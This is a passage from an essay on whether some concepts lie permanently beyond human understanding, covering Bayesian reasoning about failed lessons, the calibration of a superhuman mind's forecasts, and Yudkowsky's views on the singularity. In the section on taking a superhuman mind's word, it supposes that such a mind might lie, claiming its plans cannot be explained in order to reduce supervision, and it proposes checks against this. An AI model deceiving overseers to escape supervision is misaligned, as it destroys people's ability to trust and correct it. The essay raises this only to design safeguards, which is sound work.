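| The supposed concept is nonsense | Have two machines that both use the term apply it to the same new cases, without contact. If they agree no more often than chance, it probably means nothing |
| The teacher explains badly | Have the same teacher explain relativity, which people can certainly learn, to students who don't know it |
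| The pupils lack some background | Examine them on every idea the lesson assumes, teach them what is missing and repeat the lesson |
| The pupils had too little time | Check whether their scores were still rising when the lessons stopped, and continue if so |
| Human brains have a real limit | Give the same lessons to people whose brains differ from ours in one respect, such as how much they can hold in mind at once |

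The air conditioner is a case of missing background knowledge. An observer who watched a hundred medieval scholars puzzle over LessWrong's air conditioner blueprint might have concluded that their brains couldn't understand refrigeration, when they were missing one piece of physics.

None of the tests is perfect. Scores can stay flat for months and then jump, as children's do when they suddenly realise how counting works. The test for a real limit requires altered brains that nobody can yet produce, and a person with an altered brain might succeed only because they learned faster. Without that test, researchers can only infer a real limit by excluding the other causes they can think of, and they may miss some. For instance, a machine that teaches well might be withholding something.

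Experts can find it hard to tell nonsense from a bad explanation even when the teacher is human. In 2012 the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted some five hundred pages that he said proved the *abc* conjecture, a claim about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum. Most number theorists could understand little of them. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing the work with him in Kyoto in 2018 and concluded that a crucial step did not hold. Mochizuki answered that they had misunderstood his theory, and a few colleagues agreed with him. Years later, the two sides had still not convinced each other. The Riemann proof at least avoids this kind of dispute, because Lean has accepted it.

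### How much a failure should count

Suppose you think a concept is equally likely to lie in the low beyond or the high beyond, and tests have already ruled out nonsense. A team of experts then tries to learn it and fails. If the concept is in the high beyond, they were certain to fail. If it is in the low beyond, they still had, say, a 60 per cent chance of failing because of the teaching, their background or the time they had.

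Now imagine 200 concepts like this, half of them in the high beyond. The experts would fail with all 100 of those and with 60 of the other 100. Out of 160 failures, 100 would reflect a real limit, which is 62.5 per cent. As a formula,

P(limit given failure) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.625.

So the failure should raise your estimate only from 50 per cent to 62.5 per cent. If you began at 10 per cent, it should rise to about 16.

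If attempts fail independently, each further failure multiplies the odds of a real limit by 1/0.6, or five-thirds, and after ten failures you should be more than 99 per cent sure of one. But attempts often fail for a shared reason. Suppose that 30 of the 100 learnable concepts depend on some idea that no human has had yet, so that every attempt to teach them fails, while lessons in the other 70 fail independently, three times in seven. A single attempt to teach a learnable concept still has a 60 per cent chance of failing. But no number of failed attempts can distinguish those 30 concepts from the 100 in the high beyond, so the estimate can never go above 100 out of 130, or about 77 per cent.

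| Failed attempts | Causes independent | Causes partly shared | Same cause every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 73.5% | 70.0% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 76.3% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 76.9% | 62.5% |

European scholars' attempts to read Egyptian hieroglyphs show that a long run of failures can be misleading. In the seventeenth century Athanasius Kircher published volumes of translations that were almost entirely wrong. Like most others who tried, he believed that the signs stood for ideas, a view taken from late ancient writers. In 1822 Jean-François Champollion, who knew Coptic and had copies of the Rosetta Stone with its parallel Greek text, showed that many of the signs stood for sounds. Most of the earlier attempts had started from the same belief, so their failures over the centuries were closer to one failed attempt than to many independent ones.

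Ten teams who learn from the same teacher and textbook may all fail for the same reason, so their attempts are not fully independent. It would help to vary whatever might be causing the failure, such as the teacher, the notation, the order of topics and the pupils' training. Young pupils may be especially useful because they have fewer habits to unlearn.

The figure of 60 per cent is also too low for concepts just inside the boundary. These would be about the hardest a human could learn, and nearly every attempt to teach them would fail. If experts would fail to learn such a concept 95 per cent of the time, one failure raises the estimated chance that a concept is unlearnable from 50 per cent to only about 51. Ten independent failures would raise it about as much as the single failure did in the first example. Failed lessons are therefore least informative close to the boundary, where people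 would most like to use them.

### Taking a superhuman mind's word for it

Humans can't give an example of a fact they are unable to represent. But according to the Oxford University Press article, gods or aliens might be able to, just as we can name facts that a squirrel cannot represent. A superhuman mind could perhaps tell people which of its concepts they will never grasp.

A superhuman mind that says humans can't understand something might be mistaken, because knowing a subject doesn't make anyone a good judge of what other people can learn about it. In 1990 the psychologist Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythms of well-known songs and predict how often a listener would name the tune. They expected about half. The listeners named 3 songs out of 120. The tappers could hear the melody in their heads and forgot that the listeners couldn't. A superhuman mind might overestimate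 or underestimate human understanding just as badly. It might also lie, claiming that its plans can't be explained in order to reduce supervision.

People could test the machine's judgement by asking it for forecasts. It would list several hundred of its concepts and give the probability that a team of pupils would fail to grasp each one within a year. It would seal the list so that the forecasts didn't influence anybody, and other machines would do the teaching so that it couldn't make its forecasts come true by teaching badly.

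If 60 per cent of the lessons failed, a machine that had given every lesson a 60 per cent chance of failure would have been right on average but no help in telling which lessons would fail. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, averages the squared gap between each forecast and the result (1 for a failure, 0 for a success), so a lower score is better. The constant 60 per cent forecast would score 0.24. A machine that always forecast either 90 or 10 per cent, and was right nine times out of ten, would score 0.09.

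A good score would show that the machine could tell which lessons would fail within a year, but the high beyond is about lessons that never succeed. People could count how often it had predicted "never" for concepts that somebody later learned, but not how often it did so for concepts in the high beyond, because they would have no confirmed examples. Making few such mistakes would not be enough to make the machine credible. If it chose one concept in a hundred at random and predicted "never", its predictions would be worthless even though it would be wrong about only one learnable concept in a hundred.

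A longer record would help. Some concepts would defeat pupils for a year but not for five, and others for five years but not for twenty. If a machine had reliably told these apart, it would deserve some trust when it said "never", much as people trust a method of dating rocks beyond the ages they can check directly. Suppose the record persuaded you that the machine says "never" about 95 per cent of concepts in the high beyond and 5 per cent of other concepts. Of the 160 failures in the earlier example, it would then say "never" about 95 of the 100 that reflect a real limit and 3 of the other 60. Hearing "never" would therefore raise your estimate of the chance that a failure reflects a real limit from 62.5 to about 97 per cent.

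That would be strong evidence, but it depends on an extrapolation that no one can check. It also assumes that the machine is as honest about a plan it wants to carry out as it is about harmless geometry. Comparing forecasts from several machines, built separately and with different incentives, would reduce this worry.

If a superhuman mind told humans that they could never understand a concept, a proof would be better than an assertion, because they wouldn't need to trust the mind. The proof would show why no way of dividing up the concept could bring it within human limits. Humans might be able to understand such a proof, just as they can prove that some programs never stop even though they could never watch one run forever.

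### Whether the boundary moves

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's first paper on calculus, published in 1684, was only a few pages long, contained misprints and hardly explained its rules. Jacob and Johann Bernoulli, who were among the best mathematicians in Europe, called it an enigma rather than an explanation. They worked it out anyway, and in the 1690s Johann taught it to the Marquis de l'Hôpital, who published the first calculus textbook in 1696. Hundreds of thousands of American school pupils now take a calculus exam every year.

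In 1685 an observer might have put calculus at the edge of what humans could understand, or beyond it. Human brains have hardly changed since then, but teachers found better notation and examples, and schools began to teach algebra earlier. A baby born in 1685 would presumably have learned calculus at school if it had grown up today. Since the definition of the low beyond covers every explanation that anyone could give, calculus was on the human side of the boundary all along, and only people's estimate of the boundary would have had to change.

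In a reader comment on the Oxford University Press article, Stephen Meskin suggested that some facts used to be ineffable and no longer are. His example was the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. Nobody in 1700 could have stated this result, because nobody had the concept of a group. But a teacher could have explained groups to Leibniz, so in 1700 the concept belonged to the low beyond.

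The boundary could still move a little without any change in brains. If people stayed healthy enough to study for much longer than fifty years, they could learn some concepts that they now lack the time for. A larger population might also move it. If only one person in a hundred billion could grasp a certain idea, probably nobody alive today could, but someone later might.

### How Yudkowsky's view changed

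Yudkowsky wrote about these questions for almost twenty years, and his changes of mind show that the claim can look different when treated as a fact about the future than as a fact about the people trying to understand it. In 1998 he concluded that the singularity was beyond our comprehension, at least in its internal processes. Yet the same essay lists sixteen reasons why superhuman minds might leave room for humans, and rates each one. He gave a "moderate probability" to the idea that such minds would leave our universe, and thought it not plausible that they would live quietly among us and help only on request. In September of that year he told Hanson that Vinge's view was correct but too abstract to debate until somebody filled it out with a specific model whose assumptions people could challenge.

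His remark in 2002 that no aspect of the singularity is "knowably understandable" is weaker, because it allows for a large low beyond. It is reasonable as a claim about concepts nobody has yet tried to teach, though it would stop being true of any concept once somebody learned it. In the same essay, *Singularity Fun Theory*, he answered the worry about boredom in an endless life by imagining minds that cared about solving an ever-growing supply of new problems. He thought it was enough to find one solution humans could understand, whether or not superhuman minds would choose it. He admitted that the argument was rather shaky, since it assumed that such minds would keep part of human psychology.

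In his 2007 essay *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, Yudkowsky argued that when a phenomenon seems mysterious, that is a fact about the observer's state of mind and not about the phenomenon. His main example of the mistake is the physicist Lord Kelvin, who wrote that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond" any scientific inquiry so far. People who believed in a special life force could use it to explain anything a living body did, but not to predict what a body would do next. Yudkowsky called this kind of explanation a curiosity-stopper.

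This doesn't show that the high beyond is empty. Whether a concept lies there is partly a fact about the observer, and such a fact can be permanent. But the essay identifies a way to misuse the idea. Someone who says after every failed lesson that the concept was in the high beyond explains as little as someone who appeals to a life force. To explain anything, they would have to say in advance which lessons will fail, or where the pupils will get stuck.

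A reply in the comments under the essay adds that every claim of mystery does rule out one thing, the discovery of a plain explanation. That is true of a claim about a particular concept. The general claim that the high beyond contains something is safer from refutation, because its supporters can give up any example and expect there to be others. (A plain explanation of one part may not change many minds either. Kelvin was three years old when Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in living bodies, from chemicals, and he wrote about the powers of life decades later.)

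A month or so after that essay, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools. One expects technology to accelerate along smooth curves, one expects an intelligence explosion, and the "event horizon" school, which he associated with Vinge, expects superhuman minds to make the future different in kind. Each school has a moderate and a strong version. The strong event horizon version holds that the future after superhuman minds is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as clever as such a mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky thought the moderate versions supported one another and the strong ones tended to conflict. If nobody can predict anything about a world with superhuman minds, nobody can use today's trends in computing to predict the year 2099, or know that such minds will rapidly improve themselves. He placed himself in the intelligence explosion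 school.

By 2015 he was writing for Arbital about more specific kinds of ignorance. He had dropped the sweeping claim that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own, and he expressly rejected it in Arbital's discussion of Deep Blue. But these later writings mostly concern prediction. They don't show that humans could understand the inner workings of superhuman minds, so they don't refute what he wrote about those workings in 1998.

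### Whether calling the future unknowable stops inquiry

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who took part in the 1998 debate, complained that many discussions ended once someone said that nobody could predict anything after the singularity. He compared this to religious believers ending an argument by calling something the will of God, and thought it made people feel helpless. Hanson agreed, and told Vinge that the word "unknowable" was keeping many clever people from thinking seriously about the future. He said some of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried, and asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

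Vinge answered that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds despite his intuition that they were unknowable. He added that such speculation would be a matter of life and death if the change came slowly enough for people to influence it. Hanson remarked that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally but still liked to use the word for some reason.

The singularity deserves attention even if we can't foresee its details. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* imagines a terrorist who connects a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. People wouldn't put off dealing with the bomb just because they couldn't predict when it would go off. Admitting ignorance can also help counter exaggerated promises. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Will technology help us transcend the human condition* argues, against those who expect the singularity to let us do and be whatever we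 like, that we have no good reason to expect anything in particular. Taken literally, that goes too far, because we would then have no reason to expect disappointment either.

The best reply to Sandberg and Hanson is that people sometimes have good grounds for giving up. Squaring the circle means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. In 1775, after seeing a great many attempts at this, all of them wrong, the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine them. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that the construction is impossible. The Academy's decision closed one narrow question and did not harm geometry.

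The complaint is fair against somebody who calls the whole future unknowable, since they have no comparable experience. It is unfair when somebody names a particular concept, describes the lessons that failed and the causes they have ruled out, and says what result would change their mind. Even then, it would make sense for a few people to keep trying to teach the concept. If it really is in the high beyond, they would waste some of their time. But if it could be explained after all and everyone had given up, nobody would discover the mistake.
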